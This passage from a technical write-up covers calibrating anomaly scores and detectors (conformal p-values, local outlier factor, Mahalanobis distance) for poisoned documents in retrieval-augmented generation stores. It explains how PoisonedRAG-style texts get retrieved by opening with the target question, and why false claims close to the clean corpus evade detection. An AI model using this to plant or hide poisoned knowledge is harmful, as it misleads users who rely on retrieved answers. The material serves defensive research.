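| Division by 2 | d / 2 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Min-max | (d − min) / (max − min) | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| z-score | z = (d − mean) / standard deviation | 3.0 | 2.75 |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rank among clean scores | p = (1 + number of clean scores ≥ d) / (n + 1) | 0.013 | 0.013 |

**Division by 2** puts every possible distance between 0 and 1, which suits software that expects that range. It doesn't use any information about the clean documents, so their scores still fall in a narrow band, here from 0.04 to 0.20. An operator who chooses 0.5 because it looks like a natural threshold will flag only texts whose vectors are at more than a right angle to their nearest clean neighbour, and most encoders almost never produce such vectors.

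**Min-max** scaling rescales the clean scores to run from 0 to 1. The result depends entirely on the lowest and highest clean scores. In the example, one stray menu reduces the candidate's value from 0.84 to 0.33 and squeezes all the ordinary documents into the bottom of the range. The maximum also tends to rise as the operator scores more clean documents, so values from different months aren't comparable. A candidate that scores above the clean maximum gets a value above 1. Capping such values at 1 gives slightly unusual and extremely unusual documents the same value.

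Some software fits min-max scaling to each incoming batch instead of the clean corpus, which is worse. The highest score in a batch is then always 1, so any fixed threshold below 1 flags at least one document, even if every document is clean. For example, three clean documents with distances of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 get scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. A document with an extreme distance can also lower the score of a suspicious one enough for it to be missed. In a batch with distances of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.90, the document at 0.35 scores only 0.21.

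The **z-score** measures how many standard deviations the candidate lies above the clean mean. It adjusts for both the position and the width of an encoder's band, so z-scores from different encoders are roughly comparable. The stray menu only reduces z from 3.0 to 2.75 with 999 clean documents, but it would reduce z to 1.3 with 50 clean documents and the same mean and standard deviation. The larger danger is reading z as a probability, which assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. If they did, 0.13% of clean documents would lie three or more standard deviations above the mean. In the example, 12 of 999 (1.2%) do, about nine times as many.

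**Logistic squashing** converts z into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a document at the clean mean. Its main use is to limit how much one extreme value can contribute when an operator adds several scores. However, it barely separates extreme documents, since z = 6 gives 0.998 and z = 9 gives 0.9999. A result of 0.95 also doesn't mean that the document is 95% likely to be an injection. To get a probability, the operator would have to replace z with a·d + b and fit a and b to labelled injected and clean documents in realistic proportions. Even a fitted curve may never produce high values. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* fitted logistic curves to human ratings, and no test pair scored as high as 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected every pair.

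**Rank among clean scores** gives a number with a precise meaning, the conformal p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies it for outlier detection in general. A low p-value is suspicious. In the example, it is (1 + 12) / (999 + 1) = 0.013. The 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself and keeps the p-value above zero.

If the candidate is clean and comes from the same source as the calibration documents, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that p is at or below a level t is at most t. An operator who flags every document with p ≤ 0.01 will on average flag no more than 1% of clean documents, whatever the encoder or the shape of the distribution. The only condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the documents is equally probable. Independent draws from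 one distribution satisfy it, as *ConfHit* (2026) notes, but genuine documents on a new subject don't.

Bates and colleagues keep the calibration documents separate from those that define the score. For nearest-neighbour scores, leaving one document out at a time also works. If we pool a clean candidate with the n clean documents and score each member against all the others, the candidate's p-value is valid by symmetry. Leave-one-out scoring gives the candidate the same score but excludes it as a possible neighbour of the clean documents, which can raise their scores but never lower them. The number of clean scores at or above the candidate's therefore cannot fall, and neither can the p-value, so the false positive rate stays within the limit.

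The p-value can't distinguish between candidates above the highest clean score. They all get 1/(n + 1), here 0.001, whether their distance is 0.41 or 1.2. An operator who wants to review the strangest documents first also needs the raw distance.

### Why rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged

A function g is strictly increasing if g(x) > g(y) exactly when x > y. Applying such a function to every score leaves the order of the documents unchanged, and so leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on this order. Flagging documents with d > t is also the same as flagging those with g(d) > g(t). In the example, a raw threshold of 0.30 flags the same documents as a threshold of 0.15 after division by 2, 0.69 after min-max scaling, a z-score of 2 or a logistic value of 0.88.

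Small p-values are suspicious, so converting scores to p-values reverses their order, and using 1 − p restores it. The conversion also ties candidates that have no clean score between them, which can change AUROC slightly. A similar step function in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* changed the rank correlation with human ratings by at most 0.0007. The order is only guaranteed to be preserved if every document gets the same function. Min-max scaling fitted to each batch uses a different function each time, so it can put a clean document from one batch above an injected one from another. Local-density methods, which divide each distance by the typical spacing around the document's neighbours, can also change the order.

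Rescaling can't help an encoder that ranks documents poorly. In nine of Parupudi's encoders, a few directions account for much of the variation between vectors. Cosine had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with the correct answers on similarity, paraphrase and inference tasks for these nine, compared with 0.60 for the other ten. Removing the ten dominant directions raised the nine encoders' average to 0.42, and comparing the order of the coordinates instead of their values improved it by 0.05. Both remedies change the distances themselves. A narrow range is a separate problem. E5-large has a mean random cosine of 0.70, but Parupudi counts it among the well-spread encoders, for which no other simple measure did noticeably better than cosine. Most of the nine problem encoders are language models without embedding training, but E5-Mistral-7B, which has had that training, is also among the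 nine.

Rescaling helps a threshold keep its meaning when the encoder changes. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, people had also rated at least 0.8 only 29% to 73% of the pairs selected by a raw cosine threshold of 0.8, depending on the encoder. After calibration on several thousand rated pairs, that share was between 79% and 86% for all six encoders. The calibrated values didn't carry over to two other collections, where people had rated sentences under different instructions. The average gap between calibrated scores and human ratings was at most 0.04 on the original benchmark but between 0.06 and 0.14 on the new ones. For the same reason, a document store needs calibration on its own documents.

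The other use of rescaling is in combining scores. An example is Ramakrishnan and Balaji's two-set score, α times the distance to the benign set R minus β times the distance to the attack set A. Both distances come from one encoder, but they needn't vary by the same amount. A passage usually has some close neighbour in R, which is large, whereas its distance to the smaller set A depends on a few texts. Suppose that clean passages have a mean distance of 0.20 to R with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a mean distance of 0.60 to A with a standard deviation of 0.10. Two invented passages then compare as follows:

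| Passage | Distance to R | Distance to A | Raw score (α = β = 1) | z-score for R minus z-score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from all benign texts | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 3.0 |
| Somewhat close to a known attack | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.24 | 1.6 |

The second passage scores slightly higher with raw distances, but the first scores much higher with z-scores, because a deviation of 0.15 from the usual distance to R is much rarer than one of 0.16 from the usual distance to A. Rescaling each term before adding them changed the ranking, which rescaling the total cannot do.

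Dividing each distance by its standard deviation is the same as setting α = 20 and β = 10. Subtracting the means shifts every passage's score by the same amount, so it affects only the threshold. The weights therefore already rescale the distances, and equal weights on raw distances favour whichever distance varies more. Equal weights on z-scores are a reasonable starting point until an operator has examples of attacks and can look for better weights.

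An operator can use p-values to combine detectors without choosing weights. For example, flagging a document when either of two detectors gives it a p-value of 0.005 or less keeps the total false positive rate at or below 1%, because the total can't exceed the sum of the two detectors' rates, however closely the detectors are related.

### Thresholds from quantiles and from standard deviations

A quantile threshold flags any document that scores above a chosen share of the clean documents. With 999 clean scores and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest clean score, which is equivalent to flagging p ≤ 0.01. The candidate from the example has p = 0.013, so it would be flagged at a 5% target but not at 1%.

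The alternative is to flag scores above the mean plus κ standard deviations. With κ = 2, the threshold in the example is 0.30 and the candidate is clearly above it. With κ = 3, the threshold is 0.35 and the candidate is exactly at it. The rule needs only estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and it can place the threshold above any score the operator has yet seen. But it doesn't fix the false positive rate, which would be 2.3% at κ = 2 and 0.13% at κ = 3 if the scores were normally distributed. Without any assumption about the distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/(1 + κ²) of clean documents exceed the threshold, which is 20% at κ = 2 and 10% at κ = 3. The rate for nearest-neighbour scores probably tends to be higher than the normal figures, because many collections contain a few isolated documents whose scores fall in the upper tail.

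*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) applies the rule to a detector that flags entries in an AI agent's memory if they are unusually close to users' past queries, so a high score is suspicious there too. With κ = 2, the detector produced no false positives with five of six encoders, but it flagged 8.6% to 13.8% of clean entries with BGE-large. Raising κ to 2.5 removed those false positives but reduced the detection rate for the hardest of three attacks from 80% to 60%. The same κ can therefore give quite different false positive rates across encoders, even though the rule adjusts for each encoder's mean and standard deviation.

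The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a quantile threshold needs at least 99 clean documents for a 1% target and 999 for 0.1%. These minimums are too low in practice. The guarantee for the p-value is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, and Bates and colleagues warn that an operator with an unlucky set can have too many false positives indefinitely. For independent documents and continuous scores, the actual false positive rate follows a beta distribution, which gives these ranges for a 1% target:

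| Clean documents | Threshold | Actual false positive rate, middle 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest clean score | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 10th-highest | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 100th-highest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A thousand clean documents are a sensible minimum for a 1% target. Chunks from the same file count for less than independent documents because they resemble each other. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, say 90%, instead of only on average. These p-values are somewhat larger, so the detector catches fewer outliers.

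An operator who tries out several thresholds on the same clean scores needs a stronger guarantee. Gowda uses an inequality that covers every threshold at once. With probability 1 − δ, the share of N clean documents above any threshold is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the true share. For 200 documents and 95% confidence this is 0.096. A test in which none of 200 clean documents exceeds the threshold is thus compatible, by this bound, with a true false positive rate of nearly 10%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point takes about 18,400 documents.

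A 1% threshold flags about 100 documents in a clean upload of 10,000. An operator may prefer to keep the false discovery rate, the share of false alarms among the flagged documents, at or below a chosen level q. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most r · q / m, and flags the first r documents. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the average false discovery rate at or below q for conformal p-values, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration set.

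The coarse resolution of p-values limits the method when only a few documents are poisoned. With 999 clean documents, no p-value is below 0.001. For m = 10,000 and q = 0.1, the condition then requires r to be at least 100, so the method flags either at least 100 documents or none. To flag a single poisoned document in that upload, the operator would need at least 99,999 clean documents.

Pooling an upload's p-values to test whether it contains any outlier is riskier, because the p-values share a calibration set and an unlucky set shifts all of them in the same direction. Fisher's method, the textbook choice, adds up their logarithms and assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that if the upload is three times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. The rate approaches 50% as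 the upload grows further. They show how to correct for this by adjusting the critical value.

### How precise a mean-plus-deviations threshold is

Gowda derives a bound on the error in a threshold of the form mean plus κ standard deviations. Let τ_N be the threshold estimated from N clean scores, τ* the one that the true mean and standard deviation would give, and σ the true standard deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

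|τ_N − τ*| ≤ σ · ( 1/√N + κ/√(2(N − 1)) ) · √( 2 ln(4/δ) ).

The term 1/√N comes from the error in the mean, and the term with κ from the error in the standard deviation. For κ = 2 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the last factor is 2.96. With 50 documents, the bracket is 0.141 + 0.202 = 0.343, and the bound is 1.02σ. With 200 documents, it is 0.51σ. Gowda gives the values in units of cosine similarity and compares them with errors measured in an experiment:

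| Clean documents | Bound in standard deviations | Bound in cosine similarity | Measured error in cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.45σ | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 1.02σ | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.72σ | 0.031 | 0.019 |
| 200 | 0.51σ | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 0.32σ | 0.014 | 0.009 |

The main experiments in the paper used 50 clean documents. With that many, the bound allows a threshold meant to be two standard deviations above the mean to be anywhere from one to three above it. If the scores are normally distributed, the false positive rate could then be anywhere from 16% to 0.1%. Halving the error in the threshold takes four times as many documents, so with 200 the range narrows to between 6.7% and 0.6%.

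The bound assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The proof states this assumption for the standard deviation. For the mean, it instead relies on cosines lying between −1 and 1, which alone gives an error of up to 0.42 for 50 documents, with no factor of σ. The σ in the formula is justified only if scores are normal or have similarly thin tails. An intermediate step in the proof also gives a κ term √2 times as large as the one in the final formula, which would raise the bound for 50 documents from 1.02σ to 1.26σ. The measured errors are well below both values, so the formula is a usable guide to the number of documents, but not a strict guarantee.

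Adding calibration documents doesn't help if they are unrepresentative. Gowda also calibrated the detector with queries that increasingly differed from those in use. The false positive rate was 9% or 14% with matching queries, depending on the attack tested, 37% when half of them matched, 95% with random queries, and 97% with queries from another domain. (The paper's main results give a rate of zero at the same κ and store size, so the trend is more reliable than the exact rates.) For two of the three attacks, AUROC stayed at 0.914 and 0.816 in all four conditions, so the scores ranked documents equally well even when the threshold had become useless. For the third attack, AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.822.

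The same mismatch develops gradually when a store's content changes over time. A common response is to calibrate on a rolling window, which holds only the most recent m observations. In Gowda's detector these are users' queries. For a nearest-neighbour score, they would be the scores of recent documents that the operator has accepted as clean. A short window gives a noisy estimate, and a long one includes outdated scores. Suppose the mean clean score drifts by Δ with each new document. The estimation error is then about σ/√m. The average score in the window is m/2 documents old, so the drift adds an error of about mΔ/2. The sum of the two is smallest at

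m = (σ/Δ)^(2/3),

and at this length the total error is proportional to σ^(2/3) · Δ^(1/3).

For σ = 0.05 and a drift of one standard deviation per thousand documents, σ/Δ is 1,000 and the formula gives a window of 100. If the drift is eight times slower, the window should be four times as long, and the error halves. Gowda states the rule only up to a constant factor, which can change the window substantially. Replacing σ/√m with the full calibration bound, at κ = 2 and 95% confidence, lengthens the window in the example from 100 to about 370 documents. The rule also assumes slow, steady drift. If a hospital adds a new department's files in one day, the window contains mostly old scores until enough new documents have replaced them.

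## Distances that account for the shape of the clean corpus

A calibrated threshold still applies one distance to the whole store, but few stores cover all their subjects equally. A hospital might have hundreds of nearly identical leaflets on a common drug and only a handful of texts on a rare disease. A new text at a distance of 0.05 from the nearest leaflet may be suspicious, because the leaflets are within 0.01 of each other. A new text on the rare disease may be ordinary at 0.10, because the genuine texts on it are just as far apart. No single threshold can flag the first text and pass the second. The local outlier factor corrects for such differences in density, and Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the clean documents vary in each direction.

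### The local outlier factor

*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues), the paper that introduced the local outlier factor, uses a set of 502 points to illustrate the problem. The set has a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and two strays, one of them just outside the tight cluster. The paper shows that if every point in the loose cluster is further from its nearest neighbour than this stray is from the tight cluster, a rule based on one distance can't flag the stray without also flagging points in the loose cluster.

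Their remedy, as mentioned earlier, is to compare local densities. For a candidate p and a chosen k, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each clean document o, find its k-distance, the distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
2. For each of p's k nearest clean documents, compute the reachability distance, reach(p, o) = max( k-distance(o), d(p, o) ).
3. Average these k reachability distances. The local density of p is one divided by this average.
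4. Compute the same density for each neighbour. The local outlier factor is the average of the neighbours' densities divided by p's density.

A value near 1 means that p's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and a value well above 1 means that p is isolated compared with its neighbours. The maximum in step 2 keeps chance differences between very short distances from affecting the result.

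In an example with k = 2, the documents lie on a line, and the distance between two documents is the difference between their positions. Four leaflets are at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and four texts on the rare disease are at 1.00, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.30. One new text is at 0.08, near the leaflets, and another is at 1.40, near the texts on the rare disease.

| | New text near the leaflets | New text on the rare disease |
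|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second-nearest distance | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Mean reachability distance | 0.055 | 0.20 |
| The same mean for each of its two neighbours | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Local outlier factor | 3.67 | 1.33 |

The text on the rare disease looks more anomalous than the text near the leaflets by raw distance, whether k is 1 or 2, but less anomalous by local outlier factor. All eight clean documents have a factor of exactly 1, so a threshold of 2 would flag only the text near the leaflets. A raw-distance threshold low enough to flag that text would also flag every clean text on the rare disease.

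If a clean document has at least k exact duplicates, its reachability distances can all be zero, which makes its local density infinite. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions. Near-duplicates, such as repeated legal notices, keep the density finite but make it so high that a genuine notice with slightly different wording can get an extreme score. The local outlier factor also has no natural threshold, so an operator has to calibrate it on clean documents, like any other score.

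Correcting for density can also let injected documents through in sparse subjects, because it allows larger distances there. In the example, a false text about the rare disease at position 1.40 would pass.

### Mahalanobis distance

Clean embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, and a deviation is more suspicious in a direction where they hardly vary. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Let μ be the mean of the clean embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared distance of an embedding x is

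s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The covariance matrix of d-dimensional embeddings has d perpendicular main directions, its eigenvectors. The variance along the j-th of them is the eigenvalue λⱼ. If tⱼ is the candidate's deviation from the mean in that direction, the formula becomes

s(x) = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_d²/λ_d.

Suppose clean documents have a standard deviation of 0.20 in one direction and 0.05 in another. A candidate 0.20 from the mean in the first direction scores 0.04/0.04 = 1, while a candidate 0.20 from the mean in the second scores 0.04/0.0025 = 16, although both are the same straight-line distance from the mean.

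Basic Mahalanobis distance compares every candidate with the mean of the whole clean corpus. If the corpus covers cardiology and tax law, the mean lies somewhere between them, and a text there gets a low score even if no clean document is nearby. A local version avoids this by computing the mean and covariance only from the clean documents nearest the candidate. In Sun and colleagues' image tests, Mahalanobis distance missed many more outliers than the nearest-neighbour score.

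The covariance matrix is hard to estimate in high dimensions. With 1,536 numbers per embedding, it has about 1.18 million distinct entries. If the operator has 500 clean documents, at most 499 eigenvalues can be above zero, so the matrix has no inverse. The score can be unreliable even with more documents than dimensions, because it divides by every eigenvalue and small ones are the easiest to underestimate. For example, if the true variance is 1 in all 1,536 directions and the operator has twice as many documents as dimensions, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9, according to a standard result about random matrices. The score then gives some directions about 34 times as much weight as others only because of sampling error.

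Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, stabilise the estimate by shrinkage. They replace the sample covariance S with

Σ_β = (1 − β) · S + β · (Tr(S)/d) · I,

where I is the identity matrix and β lies between 0 and 1. Tr(S) is the sum of the eigenvalues, so Tr(S)/d is their average. The formula moves every eigenvalue towards the average and leaves the directions unchanged. For example, take eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, which average 1. With β = 0.1 they become 1.891 and 0.109. The weight of a squared deviation in the less variable direction falls from 100 to about 9, while the weight in the other direction barely changes. No eigenvalue can fall below β times the average, so the inverse exists even with few documents. As β approaches 1, the score turns into ordinary squared distance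 from the mean, apart from a constant factor.

### The right-angle argument

Xian and colleagues designed their detector for poisoned documents that consist of a question followed by whatever text the adversary wants the system to retrieve. PoisonedRAG's basic texts have the same form, but the text that Xian and colleagues add may be unrelated to the question. They tested 225 combinations of three medical collections, three encoders, five sets of questions and five kinds of added text. The poisoned document was among the top two results for 58% to 100% of the questions, depending on the combination.

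They explain these rates by a property they call orthogonal augmentation. Write f(q) for the embedding of a question q and f(q + p) for the embedding of the question followed by a text p. If f(q) and f(p) are nearly perpendicular, then

f(q + p) ≈ f(q) + v, with v · f(q) ≈ 0.

Adding p shifts the embedding roughly at right angles to f(q). The dot product of the question with the planted document is therefore

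f(q) · f(q + p) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q),

which is the question's dot product with itself. A retriever that ranks documents by dot product hardly penalises the added text. One that uses cosine similarity does penalise it, because scaling the longer vector to length 1 reduces its component along f(q). If f(q) = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the dot product stays at 1 but the cosine falls to 0.71.

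Xian and colleagues measured the angle between v and f(q) for three sets of added texts. The averages were 92.5° to 99.1° for Contriever, a general-purpose encoder, and 95.9° to 98.9° for MedCPT, a biomedical one. Angles this near 90° can arise simply because a document's embedding is close to its question's. If two vectors have the same length and are θ degrees apart, the shift from one to the other makes an angle of 90 + θ/2 degrees with the starting vector. For vectors of equal length, Contriever's figures would only mean that the documents are, on average, about 5° to 18° from their questions.

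The second reason is that clean documents are surprisingly far from the questions that retrieve them. Xian and colleagues measured the angle between the embeddings of questions and those of their five nearest passages from medical textbooks. It averaged 69° to 72° with Contriever and 41° to 53° with MedCPT. A planted document close to the question can easily outrank such passages.

From this, Xian and colleagues infer that the planted document is roughly perpendicular to the clean documents too, and that a distance based on the clean documents' distribution should detect it. With MedCPT this inference is doubtful, since 41° to 53° is far from a right angle. Even with larger angles, a text can be far from particular clean passages without being unusual for the corpus. Xian and colleagues found an angle of around 70° between two random batches of medical exam questions, which all belong to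 the same field. The right-angle property explains well why the attack works, but detection tests are needed to show whether the planted documents stand out.

### Near-perfect detection with an anchor set

The detector needs an anchor set, a collection of clean documents associated with the questions the operator wants to protect. Xian and colleagues compute μ and S from the anchors, choose β by cross-validation, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the anchors' scores, which gives a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

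Xian and colleagues report that their detector, which uses Mahalanobis distance, caught over 98% of the planted medical documents and over 95% of PoisonedRAG's texts. A simpler detector that uses only the length of the embedding vector caught fewer than half of the planted medical documents with MedCPT and with SPECTER, an encoder for scientific papers. With Contriever, it caught over 95%, about as many as Mahalanobis distance. Xian and colleagues suggest that it works with Contriever because Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors, and the planted documents differ in length from the clean ones. An adversary can change the length of a text, and scaling vectors to length 1 removes the differences this detector relies on.

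The amount of shrinkage, β, made little difference. The detection rate was 99% with β between 0.001 and 0.01, and fell to between 95% and 98% with β at 0.2. Xian and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of information about the corpus's shape.

### Weaker results on retrieved documents

A 2026 master's thesis at South Dakota State University tested two related detectors and got much weaker results. One applied a local Mahalanobis distance to the embeddings of retrieved documents, and the other applied spectral analysis to a graph of their similarities. The tests used Contriever and general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The attacks were PoisonedRAG and PoisonCraft, which optimises its texts for retrieval.

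The last column of the table gives the estimated true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, for comparison with Xian and colleagues' detection rates. The estimate assumes that clean and poisoned scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Detector | Attack and questions | AUROC | Estimated true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Mahalanobis distance | PoisonCraft, Natural Questions | 0.88 | 50% |
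| Local Mahalanobis distance | PoisonCraft, HotpotQA | 0.80 | 33% |
| Spectral analysis | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 0.80 | 32% |

Under the same assumption, catching 98% of poisoned documents at a 5% false positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.996. The difference is large even if the estimates are rough.

Spectral analysis treats each retrieved document as a node in a graph and the similarity between two documents as the strength of their link. A common version uses the graph's Laplacian matrix. Its diagonal contains each document's total similarity to the others, and its other entries are the negative pairwise similarities. The eigenvector with the smallest positive eigenvalue assigns a number to each document, and closely linked documents tend to get similar numbers.

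Suppose a query retrieves three poisoned documents and three clean ones. The poisoned documents have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the clean ones have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and any poisoned document has a similarity of 0.4 to any clean one. The eigenvector is then (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 2.4, and its signs separate the two groups. The detector still needs a rule to decide which group is poisoned. If it picks the group with the higher internal similarity, it will also flag genuine near-duplicates.

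PoisonedRAG's texts suit this approach because the texts planted for a given question share its wording and support the same false answer. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that, across three attacks and three datasets, poisoned documents were closer to each other than to clean ones in 896 of 900 cases, and a clustering program put all the retrieved poisoned documents into one group in 862 of them.

The same closeness can defeat a local Mahalanobis distance if the neighbourhood used for the covariance includes other poisoned documents. Consider only the direction that separates the two groups. Let a share ε of the neighbourhood be poisoned, and let the groups be a distance a apart with no spread of their own. The variance in this direction is ε(1 − ε)a², and each poisoned document is (1 − ε)a from the mean. Its squared distance divided by the variance is

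(1 − ε)² a² / ( ε(1 − ε) a² ) = (1 − ε) / ε.

If one of ten documents is poisoned, it scores 9. If five are poisoned, each scores 1, the same as the clean ones, however far apart the two groups are. This may be why spectral analysis did best against PoisonedRAG in the thesis, while local Mahalanobis distance did best against PoisonCraft. A detector that takes its neighbours only from a clean corpus doesn't have this problem.

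### What could explain the gap

Contamination can explain part of the weak results in the thesis, but there are also reasons to doubt that Xian and colleagues' detector would do as well in practice.

The most serious problem is that Xian and colleagues set the threshold by scoring the same anchors they had used to estimate the mean and covariance. The previous section described a similar error, in which a clean document counts as its own neighbour during calibration. With Mahalanobis distance in high dimensions, this can make new clean documents score far higher than the anchors. Suppose there are 500 anchors with 1,536 numbers each, β is 0.01, and embeddings vary equally in all directions. The anchors vary in only 499 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 1,037 is zero, which shrinkage raises to 1% of the average. The anchors don't deviate in those 1,037 directions, and they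 score about 500 each. A new clean document deviates there as much as anywhere else, so it scores about 104,000. The detector would flag every new document, clean or poisoned, so its detection rate and false positive rate would both be 100%.

Real embeddings vary very little in most directions, which makes the difference smaller. A larger anchor set also makes it smaller. Xian and colleagues don't report the size of their anchor set or a false positive rate for clean documents outside it. Their plots show clean and poisoned documents far apart, but the researchers don't say whether the clean ones were anchors. Detection falls slightly at higher β, which fits their explanation, but it would also fall if weak shrinkage had inflated the scores of all new documents.

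The anchor set also makes the task easier. The operator has to know which questions to protect and already have clean documents for them. In the medical tests, the detector then had to distinguish passages related to medical exam or biomedical research questions from texts that began with such a question. In four of the five kinds, the text continued with something unrelated to medicine, such as a student's contact details or the colours people wear on a Dutch holiday. That abrupt change of subject may be enough to make a document detectable. It can't explain the filtering rate above 95% for PoisonedRAG, whose added passages stay on the subject. But PoisonedRAG's texts also begin with the target question, which few reference passages do, and Xian and colleagues don't specify the collection, encoder or false positive rate for that test.

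An anchor set for a few cardiology questions would probably flag many genuine documents on tax law. Adding anchors on every subject in the store would reduce these false alarms, but the clean embeddings would then vary in more directions, leaving fewer directions in which a poisoned text stands out. The thesis used general-knowledge questions, which make it harder to assemble a narrow anchor set. Even if new clean documents score like the anchors, a 5% false positive rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms in the sample of about two million PubMed abstracts that Xian and colleagues used.

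*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) argues that poisoned documents lie so close to their target query that a classifier based on embeddings alone may confuse them with relevant clean documents. The paper illustrates this by plotting clean documents, poisoned documents and queries along the two directions of greatest variance. Mahalanobis distance could still work, because it gives the most weight to the directions of least variance, which the plot omits.

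Xian and colleagues could test how much their result depends on the threshold by holding back some clean documents for the protected questions and computing the mean, covariance and threshold from the rest. They could then count how many of the held-back documents the detector flags. If the share is close to 5%, the near-perfect detection is real for this attack, but it would still be unclear whether it extends to broader stores and to poisoned texts that don't open with a question.

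## Why poisoned text on the corpus's own topics escapes

The nearest-neighbour score depends on a document only through its embedding, which mostly reflects the text's subject and wording. Two texts with the same embedding get the same score, regardless of what they claim or who wrote them. Suppose a hospital's clean corpus contains the true sentence "The drug is unsafe during pregnancy". An adversary adds "The drug is safe during pregnancy", and a colleague files the canteen's opening hours by mistake. With most encoders, the false sentence would be much closer to the true one than the opening hours are to anything in the corpus, so the detector would flag the harmless opening hours and miss the dangerous false sentence.

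Embedding distance doesn't distinguish falsehoods from corrections. If the corpus contained an outdated statement that a drug was safe, a new text correcting it might differ by only one word, just as a false text might differ from a true one. The author's intent affects the score only where it changes the wording, as when the text includes an order to ignore previous instructions.

A poisoned text works only if the system retrieves it for the target question, so its embedding has to be near the question's. Genuine documents on the subject are near that question too, which limits how far the poisoned text can be from all of them.

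### How close retrieval forces a text to clean documents

Suppose the system ranks documents by cosine similarity, and the clean corpus includes the genuine documents it would retrieve for a question q. Let p be the poisoned document and c a clean one. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, because a detour through q can't be shorter than the direct route from p to c:

∠(p, c) ≤ ∠(p, q) + ∠(q, c).

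Write θ₁ for the angle between the question and its nearest clean document, and θₖ for the angle to its k-th nearest. If p reaches the top k, it is at most θₖ from the question, since otherwise k clean documents would rank above it. The clean document nearest to the question is therefore at most θₖ + θ₁ from p, and another clean document may be closer still. If the two angles add up to no more than 180°, the distance from p to its nearest clean neighbour can't exceed

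1 − cos(θₖ + θ₁).

How much this limit rules out depends on the encoder. Xian and colleagues measured the average angle between questions and passages as about 70° for Contriever and 41° to 53° for MedCPT. If every passage were at the average angle, the limit would be twice that angle. For Contriever this is 140°, a cosine distance of 1.77 out of a possible 2, which excludes almost nothing. For MedCPT it is 82° to 106°, or 0.86 to 1.28. If an encoder put questions 20° from their passages, the limit would be 40°, or 0.23, and a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would never flag a text that reaches the top k for such a question.

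The distance reaches the limit only if the question lies exactly between the poisoned document and the clean one. A globe helps to picture the other cases. Put the question at the North Pole, so that a document's angle to the question is its distance from the pole. Two documents at the same distance from the pole can be next to each other or on opposite sides, depending on their difference in longitude, φ. In general,

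cos ∠(p, c) = cos ∠(p, q) · cos ∠(q, c) + sin ∠(p, q) · sin ∠(q, c) · cos φ.

If both documents are at the same angle θ from the question, the cosine distance between them simplifies to

sin²θ · (1 − cos φ).

The same formula holds in more dimensions, where φ is the angle between the directions from the question to the two documents.

| Angle of both documents to the question | Distance at φ = 180° (the limit) | Distance at φ = 90° | Distance at φ = 30° |
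|---|---|---|---|
| 70° (Contriever) | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 53° (MedCPT, highest average) | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 41° (MedCPT, lowest average) | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 20° (hypothetical) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular, so a poisoned text unrelated to the clean passages should fall near the 90° column and could well stand out with Contriever. A poisoned text that answers the question in the same terms as a clean passage, but with one fact changed, departs from the question in almost the same direction as that passage, so the distance between them is small with any of these encoders. The same formula gives the distance between two clean passages for the same question, so a poisoned text is unusual only if its φ to the nearest clean passage is larger than the φ between clean passages.

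The triangle inequality also sets a minimum distance, which applies to adversaries who copy the question into their text:

∠(p, c) ≥ ∠(q, c) − ∠(p, q).

If a planted text is 10° from the question and the nearest clean document is 70° from it, the text is at least 60° from every clean document and scores at least 0.50. If the nearest clean document is only 20° from the question, the minimum distance falls to 10° and the minimum score to 0.02. This may partly explain why Xian and colleagues' detector worked so well on texts that begin with the question.

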